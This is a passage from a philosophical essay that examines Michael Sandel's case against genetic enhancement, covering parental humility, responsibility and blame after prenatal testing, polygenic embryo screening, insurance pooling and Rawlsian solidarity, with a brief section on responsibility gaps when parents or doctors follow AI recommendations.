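The third is more doubtful, because it relies heavily on the fact that parents don't choose their children's traits. Kahane grants that parenthood can teach openness to the unbidden, but he thinks parents learn it mainly from the child's developing will rather than from discovering her eye colour. There are also other ways to learn it. If raising children were the main one, monks and nuns would have a poor grasp of reality, which is not what religious traditions have thought. Kahane suggests natural science as another, since scientists constantly discover how things just happen to be.

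Parents who controlled their children's genes would still have many chances to learn humility. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who defends enhancement, argues that chance would still play a part even if parents could choose every gene, and Kurtulmuş concludes that there would still be room for the attitudes Sandel values. Cutas (2025), in *Sci-Fi Parenthood and the End of Love*, gives the examples of a very clever child who does not want an intellectual career and a physically gifted one who does not enjoy sport. Parents who paid for such gifts may even learn more humility from this than parents who expected nothing.

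They may instead learn resentment. Cutas is replying to the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents who select a child for intelligence, looks or temperament show her that their love is conditional, and that no later affection can undo this. Gheaus also thinks that such parents will have less to discover about their child and will take less spontaneous delight in her. Most of Gheaus's argument concerns harm to the child, which Sandel's argument does not depend on, but it describes what might happen if transforming love became dominant before birth.

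Cutas answers that when parents select an embryo there isn't yet a child to love, since love develops in a relationship. She points out that people who adopt often have preferences about age, sex and ethnicity, and that we praise them for adopting. Plenty of parents conceive for worse reasons than wanting a clever child, such as needing an heir or doing what everyone else does, and nobody knows how such motives affect families. These replies show that selection needn't make love conditional. But Cutas concedes that parents may unintentionally tell a child she wasn't right as she was. This worry seems stronger for editing than for selection, because parents who select a child haven't altered her.

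### Tutors and contraceptives

Sandel himself raises the comparison between genetic enhancement and expensive schools, tennis camps and coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance test. If we admire parents who pay for these, why not admire parents who pay for genes? Defenders of enhancement often argue this way. According to *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Buchanan sees the new biomedical techniques as an extension of older tools such as education, farming methods and legal institutions. *Human Enhancement Ethics* describes the same strategy, which includes asking how taking modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is fundamentally different from drinking a good cup of tea.

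Sandel largely accepts the comparison between genetic enhancement and intensive tutoring, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the two may be alike because something was already wrong with the tutoring. As Streiffer notes, he thinks enhancement extends a disturbing trend of "hyperparenting".

This is consistent, but it weakens his case against the technology. Suppose one couple hires a tutor for a term because their daughter is behind in fractions, while another has had their son tutored six days a week since he was five and looks up his class ranking every night. Sandel's argument applies to the boy's parents and hardly at all to the girl's, because the two couples regard their children differently. It should also distinguish between a couple at the clinic who glance at a score they were going to receive anyway and a couple who go through round after round hoping for a child who will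 become a concert pianist. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock says in a 2008 *Lancet* article that opponents of enhancement really object to a style of parenting and should discuss that instead. Kahane likewise thinks that if shallow values are the problem, we should try to change the values.

Sandel could point to one difference between tutoring and embryo selection. A tutored boy can yawn, fail the test or say that he hates algebra, and his parents have to decide how to respond, so their accepting love may correct their transforming love. When parents rank embryos, there is nobody yet to accept. Cutas says this in their defence, but it also means that accepting love cannot yet correct transforming love. The parents can still accept the child fully when she arrives, as adoptive parents do. Selection therefore carries a somewhat greater risk than tutoring, though tutoring a child six days a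 week for several years could easily do more damage than selecting an embryo.

Ordinary family planning is a harder test for Sandel's argument. Birth control is a form of control, as Kahane remarks, and people also choose whom they have children with. If living with chance taught us so much, we could have more of it by assigning spouses by lottery, or by making contraception compulsory but randomly flawed, so that conception was always possible and never predictable. Kahane trusts that nobody thinks declining these proposals disfigures parents' relation to their children.

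Cutas uses a real case, the last two decades of Ceaușescu's Romania, when the state heavily restricted abortion and contraception was largely unavailable. Many women died after backstreet abortions. These conditions left much unbidden, but they also made sex dangerous, and Cutas argues that contraception can allow spontaneity and intimacy. The Romanian state was itself exercising mastery, so the case doesn't refute Sandel, but it does show that taking control away from parents needn't bring them humility or love.

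Sandel could reply that a contraceptive pill affects when a child is born, not what she will be like. This distinction is real, but it doesn't cover the choice of a partner. That choice affects the traits of any children, and by Sandel's own account people make it partly because of qualities they find attractive. He therefore can't object to all influence over what a child will be like, only to too much of it, and none of the four premises specifies how much is too much.

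### A ban, a reason or a warning

Sandel's argument could support a prohibition on enhancement, a reason for parents to weigh against others, or only a warning about character. A reviewer at the blog Crooked Timber observes that Sandel doesn't explicitly advocate a prohibition in *The Case against Perfection*. Buchanan, whose main work on the subject is *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), nonetheless reads him as holding a view nearly as strong. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) explains that Buchanan reads him this way because Sandel describes what is wrong with enhancement but never weighs it against the benefits. Buchanan thinks this makes sense only if Sandel believes he has a conclusive reason against enhancement, one that so obviously outweighs the reasons in favor that no weighing is needed. Buchanan argues that the attitude of mastery is not a conclusive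 reason.

Douglas agrees, and adds that an attitude is a motive, whereas liberals generally require harm to others before restricting a voluntary practice. Sandel rejects much of liberalism, so this may not persuade him. But he has also said that he doesn't regard the desire for mastery as a sin that no good result could outweigh, so he has to allow some weighing, and the case for a ban fails on his own terms.

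The argument still gives parents a reason against enhancement, but usually a weak one. The loss it identifies falls on the parents, who routinely accept losses for their children's sake. If a safe procedure would give their daughter twenty more healthy years, few couples would refuse it to protect their own humility, and refusing would be rather self-absorbed. Height is different because being tall brings social advantages mainly by comparison with other people. As Kurtulmuş points out, if every couple selects for height, their efforts cancel out. When a child stands to gain so little, even a modest risk to her parents' character could be enough reason not to select for it.

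Sandel's argument works best as a warning about character. Read that way, it doesn't depend on a boundary between therapy and enhancement, or on any claim about what most parents want. It applies equally to medical enhancement and intensive tennis coaching, and a couple can act on it by asking beforehand how they would feel if their son turned out short and hated tennis.

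## Responsibility when chance becomes choice

In *The Case against Perfection*, Sandel argues that responsibility is one of the things that would change if we stopped seeing talents as gifts. Some critics fear that enhancement will weaken responsibility because a drug or a gene replaces effort. Sandel thinks the real problem is "the explosion, not the erosion, of responsibility." As people put less down to chance and more down to choice, parents become responsible for choosing the right traits or failing to choose them. Nobody expects a father to explain why his son is short, but people might begin to if he could have picked a taller son. Athletes likewise become responsible for having the talents their teams need. A coach can already blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place when he misses a rebound, and Sandel imagines a future coach who blames him for being too short.

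The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on anybody's motives, unlike the argument from humility. Parents with no drive to mastery would still have to answer for what they chose, and parents who refused the technology would have to answer for refusing it. The burden may fall mostly on this second group. The claim is also easier to test, since researchers can ask people whom they blame.

### Causing, answering and taking the blame

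A woman who unknowingly carries a gene for a disease and passes it to her son has helped to cause his illness, but nobody can sensibly ask her why she did it. If she had turned down a doctor's offer of a test, people could ask her why. She might have a good answer, such as that she would have wanted the boy either way, and they would have grounds to blame her only if her answer wasn't good enough. So a person can cause something without having to justify it, and having to justify it doesn't mean they deserve blame. *On Being Genetically "Irresponsible"* draws similar distinctions. When we tell parents to take responsibility for their children's genes, we might want them to shoulder a burden, admit blame, or act beforehand.

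Parents can feel guilty about things they didn't choose. In *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations*, practitioners discussed couples whose child has a condition caused by a new mutation. A detailed test can sometimes show where the mutation began. The practitioners thought couples would be reassured to learn that it arose in the embryo, because it was "something that they didn't have anything to do with". They expected guilt if the test traced it to the mother or the father, although in both cases the parents had not chosen the mutation and could not have prevented it. Chance has therefore never fully protected parents from guilt, and some of the protection it did give came from not knowing where the mutation began.

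Sandel conflates being asked to explain a choice with being blamed for it. To say that parents "fail" to choose the right traits is already to blame them, but strictly speaking, a new option only makes it possible that someone will ask them to explain themselves. Whether they are then blamed depends on which explanations other people accept.

### How an option removes a default

According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) challenges the assumption that an extra option can't hurt you because you don't have to take it. David Velleman, another philosopher, explains in *Against the Right to Die* that a new option also takes away the possibility of going without it by default. If a colleague invites you to dinner, you can no longer be absent without having refused, so you might sensibly accept and still wish she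 hadn't invited you.

Prenatal testing, one of Dworkin's own cases, works in the same way. Before the test exists, a couple has a child with Down's syndrome by chance. Once a midwife offers them the test, they can accept or decline it, but they can't have an untested pregnancy without deciding to have one. If they decline and the child has the syndrome, their relatives may see his condition as partly the couple's doing. People who think you chose something feel entitled to ask why, so the couple now needs a reason, and anyone who finds it poor can blame them. This can happen even if they decided perfectly. The midwife couldn't have spared them by first asking whether they wanted to hear about a test, because that question raises the same issue. If they take the test and it finds the syndrome, they face a further decision, and class notes from Pomona College predict that other people will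 press them in both directions.

Writing about euthanasia, Velleman worries that once a seriously ill patient has a legal right to die, people will see staying alive as something the patient does, and may expect him to justify it. Velleman assumes that patients never choose wrongly, to show that mistakes are not his concern. Stith (2011) gives a more mundane example in which the law lets people sell their organs. A woman who asks her relatives for a loan might then be told that she could have had plenty of money by selling a kidney. She may be right to keep both kidneys, but her relatives will have less sympathy for her.

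Yet nobody asks us to justify many of our choices. A father could have had children with a taller woman, but nobody expects him to explain why he didn't. We also decline gym memberships and extended warranties without explaining ourselves. People seem to need a reason for refusing an option mainly when somebody formally offers it and most others accept. If so, the technology doesn't cause the explosion of responsibility by itself, and much depends on how clinics and neighbours treat people who refuse.

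Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher (not Gerald Dworkin), describes the same change across a whole society. In Prospect's *Playing God* (1999), he calls the boundary between chance and choice "the spine of our morality". We hold people responsible for what they do with their inheritance but not for the inheritance itself, so our judgements become unreliable when science moves that boundary. This happened before, when doctors learned to keep dying patients alive past the point where life meant anything to them and people's convictions about euthanasia changed.

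Dworkin expects genetic design to disturb us more, because our bodies have always been the clearest example of something that matters enormously but that we can't alter. A woman may be proud of the looks she was born with, but she can only be pleased with looks a cosmetic surgeon gave her. Dworkin asks what would happen to our pride if our parents and their geneticists had designed our looks before we were born. Blame would shift as well. A man born with a crooked back can curse fate, but he has had no one to blame unless someone harmed him in the womb, for example by smoking. Public obligations might also change, since we feel we owe more to victims of industrial accidents than to people injured by lightning.

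Sandel could accept nearly all of this, but Dworkin draws the opposite conclusion from it. He says that people who dread genetic engineering are afraid of losing their grip on what is wrong, which he calls moral free fall. He thinks we should take up that challenge and that it would be cowardly to turn back. He is right that the discomfort of rethinking our values doesn't show that the old ones were correct. But he writes as though we had discovered that some of our moral assumptions were mistaken, when they would become mistaken only because we had built the technology. A person who would rather not build it needn't be hiding from the truth, since she may understand the choice and think that couples would be better off if nobody offered it to them.

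### Whom people blame

Marteau and Drake (1995), in *Attributions for disability*, tested whether people blame a mother who declines a test. Pregnant women, other members of the public, geneticists and obstetricians in Germany, Portugal and the UK each read one of two short stories in which a woman gave birth to a child with Down's syndrome. In one story she had declined a test, while in the other the hospital had never offered her one. Participants rated how much control she had had over the outcome and how far she and health professionals might be to blame.

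In all three countries and in every group, the woman's screening history affected ratings of control and blame more than anything else did. People thought the woman who had declined screening had control over what happened, and they partly blamed her for it. Each participant read only one story, so these ratings didn't come from comparing two women side by side. Asking about blame can still produce it, because people who would never have raised the matter may circle a number when asked. Marteau and Drake wanted others to repeat the work using people's spontaneous remarks, and with people who had experience of such births.

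When researchers later gave similar stories to 97 neonatologists, the doctors also attributed more control and more blame to a woman who had refused screening. Doctors who blamed her more reported giving parents more negative information about the syndrome. That is worrying if it reflects what they do in practice, because parents would hear a gloomier account of their baby from someone who disapproved of their decision.

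But strangers' blame doesn't show how the parents themselves fare. Hall, Bobrow and Marteau (2000), in *Psychological consequences for parents of false negative results on prenatal screening*, studied the parents of 179 children with Down's syndrome aged two to six. Some parents had declined a test, some had never been offered one, and some had taken a test that wrongly reassured them. On the whole they had adjusted well, whatever their screening history. False reassurance seemed to do a small amount of lasting harm, so the parents who fared slightly worse were ones who had accepted a test.

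Women can regret taking a prenatal test even when it finds nothing wrong. Hirose, Shirato and colleagues (2020), in *Postpartum questionnaire survey of women who tested negative*, surveyed 526 women a year after such a result. Thirty-five of them, or 6.7%, regretted having the test and blamed themselves for taking it. This fits Gerald Dworkin's argument, since a woman who has been offered a test can't undo the offer by accepting or declining it. The survey also suggests that the harm is usually modest, since few women reported this regret and about three-quarters of those who did said they would take the test again.

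Having a test can replace not having it as the default. HealthDay's *Mothers of Children With Down Syndrome Report Need for Improved Screening Communications* (2025) describes a British survey of 317 such mothers, in which 83% had seen screening as routine and 54% had accepted the first screening with little consideration, though most of the mothers knew it was optional. For many of these women, screening had become roughly what happens unless somebody objects.

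Testing can also become a duty. *Decision making on antenatal screening results*, a study of women in Shanghai and Duyun, found 22 women, mostly from Duyun, who strongly agreed that testing is part of being a good mother and didn't find the decision hard. One of them asked how a woman who gave birth to an unhealthy baby could be a good mother. In *A perfect society*, a set of Swedish interviews about genetic screening before pregnancy, a bioethicist feared that voluntary testing could also come to feel like a duty, because people whose neighbours and sisters had been tested might feel irresponsible if they refused. Many of the other interviewees denied that parents have any such duty.

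Sandel seems to be right that a new option can lead people to blame parents for what used to be bad luck. His word "explosion" is probably too strong, at least for Down's syndrome. The blame in Marteau and Drake's study was partial, most parents cope, and where testing is routine, a woman who accepts it has little need to justify her choice.

### Answering for three points

Prenatal tests for Down's syndrome look for a definite condition, whereas an embryo's polygenic score for intelligence predicts rather little. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were nevertheless offering IQ predictions to people choosing among embryos. Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000. Later that year Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". The American College of Medical Genetics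 and Genomics had already said in 2024 that polygenic testing of embryos was not ready for clinical use.

The American public was more welcoming. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that US adults showed high approval of the screening and interest in it, but also had serious concerns about its effects on society. In a second sample, people who saw the concerns at the start of the survey approved less often than those who saw them at the end. This was mostly because more of them were uncertain, and they were only slightly more likely to disapprove.

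If a score explains 5% of the variance in a trait with a standard deviation of 15 points, as IQ tests have, a couple who choose the highest-scoring of five embryos can expect a gain of about 2.8 points over picking one at random. The trait's total variance is 225, of which the score accounts for 11.25. About half of the variation in such a score is among siblings, which leaves roughly 5.6 among the couple's own embryos, or a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.16 times 2.4 is about 2.8.

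Parents who choose among embryos still leave most of the variation among siblings to chance. If half of the trait's total variance lies within families, the standard deviation among siblings is about 10.6 points, and removing the part that the score predicts reduces it only to 10.3. The child the parents picked as the best of five would still fall below the average for their possible children about four times in ten. Even this estimate slightly overstates the benefit of selection, because researchers usually estimate scores by comparing people from different families. Such scores partly reflect the homes people grew up in, and all five embryos would share a home.

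The couple may now face questions about the whole of their daughter's intelligence, though they influenced only a small part of it. Someone who learns that they ranked their embryos may blame her bad marks on a poor choice, and someone who learns that they declined may think they neglected her. They may also have to explain her health, because the embryo with the best score for intelligence will often not be the one with the lowest risk of diabetes, and they will knowingly pass over one to pick the other.

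People might not blame parents much for declining the test. If it makes so little difference, a reasonable observer should see declining it as a small matter, like not playing Mozart to a baby. Researchers could check this by repeating Marteau and Drake's experiment with an embryo test, telling some participants how weak the prediction is and showing others only the company's advertisement. If blame matched the actual size of the gain, there would be much less reason to worry.

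### When the responsibility is welcome

Defenders of the technology can reply that being able to help brings new responsibility. Before anyone knew that smoking harms a fetus, a pregnant smoker wasn't responsible for that harm. Now she is, and few of us would give up the knowledge to relieve her of the responsibility. If a couple could safely spare their daughter a painful disease and didn't bother, it seems right that she should be able to ask them why.

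*Affecting future individuals* applies this reasoning to gene editing. It argues that without editing, a couple already using in vitro fertilization may implant an embryo with a genetic disease if the child will have a life worth living. Once clinics can edit embryos, a child who grows up with a disease that doctors could have treated in the embryo has a legitimate complaint. The parents therefore have an obligation to treat the embryo, at least for diseases that meet certain criteria.

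That is persuasive for a serious disease and a safe treatment, and Sandel can accept it because he exempts healing. But it doesn't carry over to ranking embryos. An embryo would presumably become the same child with or without editing, so a child born ill can complain that his parents didn't treat him. A short boy can't complain that his parents should have picked a taller embryo, because that embryo would have become somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. His parents may still have had a reason to pick the other embryo, but they didn't wrong him by picking his.

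Other people may also have a complaint. A Dutch family doctor in *Qualitative study of GPs' views and experiences* thought that parents who can prevent the birth of a disabled child have a responsibility to do so, since society bears the burden. But an interviewee in *A perfect society* pointed out that Sweden has decided not to consider whether people make responsible decisions. A country can therefore offer a test without penalizing people who decline it, though whether its citizens would keep supporting that rule depends on their solidarity.

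### Ignoring the machine, or hiding behind it

Advice from AI systems could turn many more defaults into decisions. Suppose a school's AI system recommends extra reading lessons for a six-year-old whose parents had noticed nothing wrong. They think she is fine and don't sign her up. If she is struggling at nine, the school will have a record that they ignored a warning, whereas without the recommendation they would only have failed to notice a problem.

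Doctors may already face something like this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged him less liable if he had followed the advice than if he had rejected it. But rejecting that advice also meant giving an unusual treatment, which people might have held against him anyway. When the system recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect him.

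The philosopher Andreas Matthias made nearly the opposite prediction in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behavior. A system that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither could foresee. If it does harm, Matthias argues, nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

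The responsibility gap looks narrower if we distinguish being to blame for something from having to justify it. Perhaps nobody at the company could have known that its program would steer one particular girl away from mathematics. But somebody decided to sell schools a program whose behaviour nobody could predict, and we can ask that person to justify the decision. There may still be nobody who deserves the blame for what happened to the girl.

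John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks we should welcome some of these gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices where every option leaves some serious moral claim unmet, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and if she hands the decision to a colleague, he has the guilt instead. A program can't feel guilty, so Danaher argues that delegating some of these choices to machines could be better than having people make them.

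This relief is much like what Sandel valued in chance. A couple who can't decide between an embryo with a lower risk of diabetes and one with a lower risk of depression might let a program pick, and feel less burdened by the choice. Danaher's argument is much less attractive when one option was better and the program missed it, because the responsibility gap would protect the company from having to answer to the people it had harmed.

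Letting a program choose their child also brings a couple relief only if nobody asks them why they delegated the choice. By Gerald Dworkin's reasoning, the chance to hand over a decision is one more option, and somebody who has it can no longer decide for herself by default. While few people use such programs, couples who do will have to explain themselves to the grandparents, but if nearly everyone comes to use them, couples who choose for themselves will have to explain why.

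Following the advice may not be much of a choice either. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, the philosopher Scanlon describes someone rushing to finish a project who clicks "Agree" on terms he hasn't read. He did choose, but it would be harsh to hold him to everything in the small print. Tired parents who accept a program's recommendation are in much the same position.

Both predictions could therefore come true in the same clinic. If things go badly, a couple who implanted the embryo that the program ranked first can say they followed its recommendation, and the company can say it only gave them odds. A couple who picked the embryo ranked fourth, because they disliked ranking embryos at all, would have nobody else to blame.

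## Solidarity and the natural lottery

Sandel did not mention solidarity when he put his case to the President's Council in 2002. He added it two years later in *The Case against Perfection*, where he argues that the more aware we are of the part chance plays in our lives, the more reason we have to share our fate with others. The Crooked Timber review of *The Case against Perfection* suggests that solidarity may matter more to him than humility or responsibility.

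Sandel supports the claim in two ways. First, people with insurance share their risks because they don't know who will fall ill. Second, he thinks successful people will share what they have if they see that they didn't earn all of it. He knows that these reasons for sharing differ, and calls insurance only a "simulacrum of solidarity". But he thinks perfect genetic knowledge would end the first just as perfect genetic control would erode the second. The parallel is misleading, because a discovery that destroys the first reason can leave the second untouched or even strengthen it.

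### Why strangers share their risks

Suppose a hundred people buy health insurance for a year. Fifty have expected costs of 100 each and fifty have expected costs of 500 each, but nobody knows who is in which half. The insurer expects to pay out 50 × 100 + 50 × 500 = 30,000, so if we ignore overheads, it charges everyone 300. Each customer is equally likely to be in either half, so this is a fair price for each of them even if they don't care about one another.

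Each member then learns from a test which half she is in. The healthier fifty are paying 300 for cover worth 100, so they leave. The insurer has to raise 25,000 from the fifty who remain, so the premium rises to 500. The total cost of illness is unchanged, but the pool no longer moves 200 a year from each healthier member to a less healthy one.

Most people dislike risk, so they won't leave as soon as the premium exceeds their expected costs. Suppose each of them will pay up to 60 more than those costs, and the test makes mistakes. If it sorts 80% of people correctly, someone with a good result has expected costs of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 500 = 180. She would pay at most 240, which is less than the premium of 300, so she still leaves. If it sorts only 60% correctly, her expected costs are 260 and she would pay up to 320, so she stays. On these figures, people with good results stay in the pool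 if the test is right no more than 65% of the time. Most polygenic scores are weak predictors, so they may do little damage to the pool.

Prediction causes all the damage in this example, since nobody has changed a gene. Control might even help. If doctors could bring the costs of the second fifty down to 100, everyone would pay 100 and nobody would have a reason to leave the pool. Sandel says that insurance markets imitate solidarity only while people neither know nor control their own risks, but control threatens the pool mainly when some people have it and others don't. So the insurance example gives him an argument against genetic testing, which he does not want to oppose, and hardly any argument against enhancement.

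### What insurers may ask

Governments have mostly responded by restricting insurers' use of genetic information. Sandel mentioned in 2004 that the US Senate had voted to prohibit genetic discrimination in health insurance. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers from using genetic information to refuse people or set their premiums but doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Florida extended the protection to those three in 2020. Canada went further in 2017 by making it a crime to demand a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract, and its Supreme Court upheld the law in 2020. Under a code they agreed with the government in 2018, British insurers may ask for only one predictive result, for Huntington's disease, and only on life policies above £500,000. Australia's government announced in 2024 that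 it would ban life insurers from using genetic test results against their customers.

Customers can still learn the test results that these rules keep from insurers. In the example, a ban on asking about the test would keep the premium at 300 only until the healthy fifty read their results and left. People with bad results also have a reason to buy more insurance. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and colleagues found in *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2010) that Americans carrying the Huntington's mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance, though Huntington's is an extreme case because the test is so accurate.

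A ban on insurers asking for genetic test results therefore works best where people can't easily leave the insurance pool. A tax-funded health service keeps its healthier patients' contributions even when they learn their risks, because they have to pay anyway. But a law about DNA would do little to keep a pool together if an insurer could predict a customer's health from her shopping and sleep. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess individual risk and set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, which subjects them to oversight and documentation duties but doesn't forbid insurers to use them.

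Compulsory membership stops healthy people from leaving an insurance pool, but in a democracy they can vote to end the requirement. They need some reason to keep paying once they know they will probably pay in more than they get back.

### Talents as a common asset

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the distribution of talents and health at birth a natural lottery. He argued that nobody deserves a good draw, just as nobody deserves to be born into a rich family. He thought that even the willingness to work hard depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. So if incomes follow what the market will pay for talent, they depend on things nobody deserves credit for.

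Rawls allows inequalities that leave the worst-off better placed than they would otherwise be. Suppose that equal pay would give everybody 20, while paying surgeons 60 would attract enough good ones to raise the poorest people to 25. Rawls prefers the second arrangement. When he calls the distribution of talents a common asset, he means that everyone should gain from the differences in people's talents, not that anyone else owns the surgeon's.

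Rawls also asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or social position. This is much like asking the hundred customers to agree on a premium before the test, except that he wants us to keep to the agreement after we know the results. The two arguments for sharing therefore lead to different conclusions for someone who has seen her result. A woman who learns that she is in the healthy half loses her selfish reason to stay in the pool. But she also learns that she was lucky, so if luck is a reason to share, she now has more reason to stay.

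Sandel adopts most of this. He asks why the successful owe anything to the least advantaged, and says that the best answer "leans heavily on the notion of giftedness". The successful have their talents by good fortune, so it would be conceited of them to think they are entitled to everything the market pays for those talents.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a well-known objection to this step, which is that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. Nobody deserves two working kidneys, for example, but the government may not take one. Sandel himself made a related objection to Rawls in his first book, *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, in 1982. He argued that even if I don't deserve my talents, it doesn't follow that society deserves the proceeds, unless I already belong to some community that has a claim on me. This good objection also applies to what he wrote in 2004.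 Luck weakens the surgeon's claim to keep everything, but it doesn't establish who should have the rest. Sandel says that we are "indebted" for our gifts, but if there is no giver, it is hard to see why the surgeon would owe this debt to her poorer neighbours, unless she already owes them something as fellow citizens.

*Levelling the playing field* also asks whether the genetic lottery can be called unfair at all, since nobody brought it about. Rawls has a better answer to this doubt in *A Theory of Justice*. He agreed that the natural distribution is neither just nor unjust, but thought institutions can deal with it unjustly, as when a school has no ramp for a girl who can't walk.

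### Luck that somebody else arranged

Sandel fears that once people can choose their genes, the successful will regard themselves as self-made and the poor as "simply unfit". But the reviewer at Crooked Timber, who largely agrees with Sandel, says that it would be no more rational for a daughter to take credit for talents her parents selected than for talents nature gave her. She would be lucky to have parents who could pay the clinic, just as a child is lucky to have parents who can pay for a good school.

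Kurtulmuş points out that genes aren't the only source of luck. Two people with equal genetic endowments may still have unequal luck if one graduates into a boom and the other into a recession.

So enhanced people would still have reason to share, but Sandel worries that they might not notice it. If everyone knew that two classmates had equally good genes, people might be quicker to attribute the difference between them to effort and forget the recession. And an enhanced person who works hard may well deserve some credit. *Enhancement and desert* examines the argument that enhanced people deserve less because they are less responsible for what they achieve, and concludes that enhancements generally don't reduce responsibility. That conclusion supports the claim that the athlete on a safe steroid deserves her prize money, but it gives her no particular reason to feel humble about it.

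The Crooked Timber review instead locates the danger in how we see other people. We may come to think that a slow learner's parents should have dealt with the problem, as some people already think about parents who decline a prenatal test. For example, Sandel quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying that people who are really stupid have a disease, and that he would like to get rid of it to help "the lower 10 percent". Watson meant this kindly, but it would be uncomfortable to hear for people in that group who had not been cured.

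Enhancement could also affect the duty to aid, which Kamm discusses in her critique of Sandel. If the need is serious, though, its source seems to matter little. A man who can't find work because his parents declined an enhancement is as hungry as one who has the same abilities by chance. We even send helicopters to rescue climbers who ignored the weather forecast. Marginal Revolution's *What's wrong with perfection?* (2004) makes a similar point about feelings, remarking that anyone who wants to arouse sympathy should hold up a picture of a young child with birth defects. People usually feel that sympathy without first asking whether the parents had a test.

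But rescue is only part of what Sandel means by solidarity. Much of a welfare state's work is moving money between people who are all getting by, through pensions, child benefits and progressive taxes. A duty to aid the desperate doesn't cover these transfers. To support them, the well-off would need to believe that they have no claim to keep all of their advantage, and here the source of the advantage does seem to matter.

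### Correcting the lottery

If the natural lottery is arbitrary, we could compensate the people who lose it or try to prevent them from losing. Sandel reports, with some surprise, that Rawls briefly endorses noncoercive eugenics in *A Theory of Justice*, on the grounds that everyone has an interest in greater natural assets and that people would want the best endowment for their descendants.

Buchanan, Brock and colleagues take up the same question in *Genes, Justice, and Human Nature* (2012), a chapter of *From Chance to Choice* (first published in 2000). They start from the worry that the genetic revolution won't benefit everyone equally and could leave some people much worse off, but they also hold that justice may require intervening in the natural lottery. Buchanan had already argued in *Equal Opportunity and Genetic Intervention* that several leading theories of justice have this radical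 implication, though their proponents are reluctant to admit it. If intervention is safe, effective and the best way to meet the demands of justice, equal opportunity provides a strong prima facie case for it.

Philosophers disagree about how much genetic bad luck justice requires us to correct. Luck egalitarians think that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, and according to *Justice*, this seems to commit them to enhancement as well as treatment. For example, a healthy boy who will grow to only 160 centimetres has no disease, but he may still be at a disadvantage. *From Chance to Choice* proposes only to bring the losers of the genetic lottery up to the level of normal competitors, who can be short or rather slow. This standard is more practical, but it fits poorly with the reason for correcting bad luck at all, since the boy no more deserves his height than he would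 deserve a disease.

Sandel values the awareness of luck partly because it leads the fortunate to help the unfortunate, so it would be perverse to keep people unfortunate to preserve that awareness. The philosopher Tom Hurka, commenting on the Crooked Timber review, asks whether we would have greater solidarity if we left broken bones unset, so that people limped for life. A Marginal Revolution post raises the same question about malaria and tuberculosis. The Crooked Timber reviewer imagines raising the intelligence of only those in the lower part of the distribution. He accepts that solidarity might suffer a little, but thinks the benefit to them would be worth it.

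Sandel can answer the point about broken bones by exempting healing, though healing a leg overcomes luck as much as lengthening one does. He has no good answer to the reviewer's example, because an enhancement that goes first to the worst-off directly achieves what solidarity is supposed to bring about, without relying on anyone's generosity. Saletan called Sandel's position "egalitarian fatalism", which is a little unkind but fits a view on which we share the results of the lottery and don't change them.

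The example depends on who gets the enhancement. *Enhancing the collectivist critique* observes that Sandel assumes parents will be choosing for themselves in a free market, without adequate regulation. He mentions subsidies but sets the matter aside, because unequal access isn't what troubles him. Yet unequal access may matter more to solidarity than anything else. If the rich buy ten points of intelligence and the poor buy none, the two groups will have less in common, and both will notice. A public programme that started with the worst off would have the opposite effect.

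### Do people share because of luck?

Sandel also makes the factual claim that people share more when they think about how much they owe to chance. Economists have tested a similar claim by letting people redistribute other people's money.

Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden ran the best-known of these experiments, published in 2020 as *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*. They hired workers online and gave one worker in each pair six dollars and the other nothing. Members of the public in the United States and Norway then decided whether to move some of the money, with no effect on their own pay. Some learned that a lottery had decided who got the money, while others learned that the paid worker had done the job better. In both countries people accepted much more inequality when it came from performance. Americans accepted more of it than Norwegians, who were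 roughly twice as likely to divide the money equally even when one worker had done better. Losing some of the money in the transfer had much less effect on people's choices than changing the source of the inequality.

The same economists, joined by Erik Sørensen, later extended the work to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries in *Fairness across the World*. Participants again cared considerably more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it, though people in different countries disagreed about whether inequality due to luck is unfair. So Sandel is right that many people treat luck as a reason to share. But his argument requires the winners to recognize their own luck and act on it, whereas these participants were judging strangers, and the experimenters had told them exactly what was luck.

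In *It's Not Just How the Game Is Played, It's Whether You Win or Lose* (2019), Mario Molina, Mauricio Bucca and Michael Macy had people play a card game with rules that could favour whoever was already ahead. Winners were more likely than losers to call the game fair, and they tended to credit their own skill, even when the rules had helped them. People can presumably also overlook advantages they were born with if they can overlook one they have just gained in a game.

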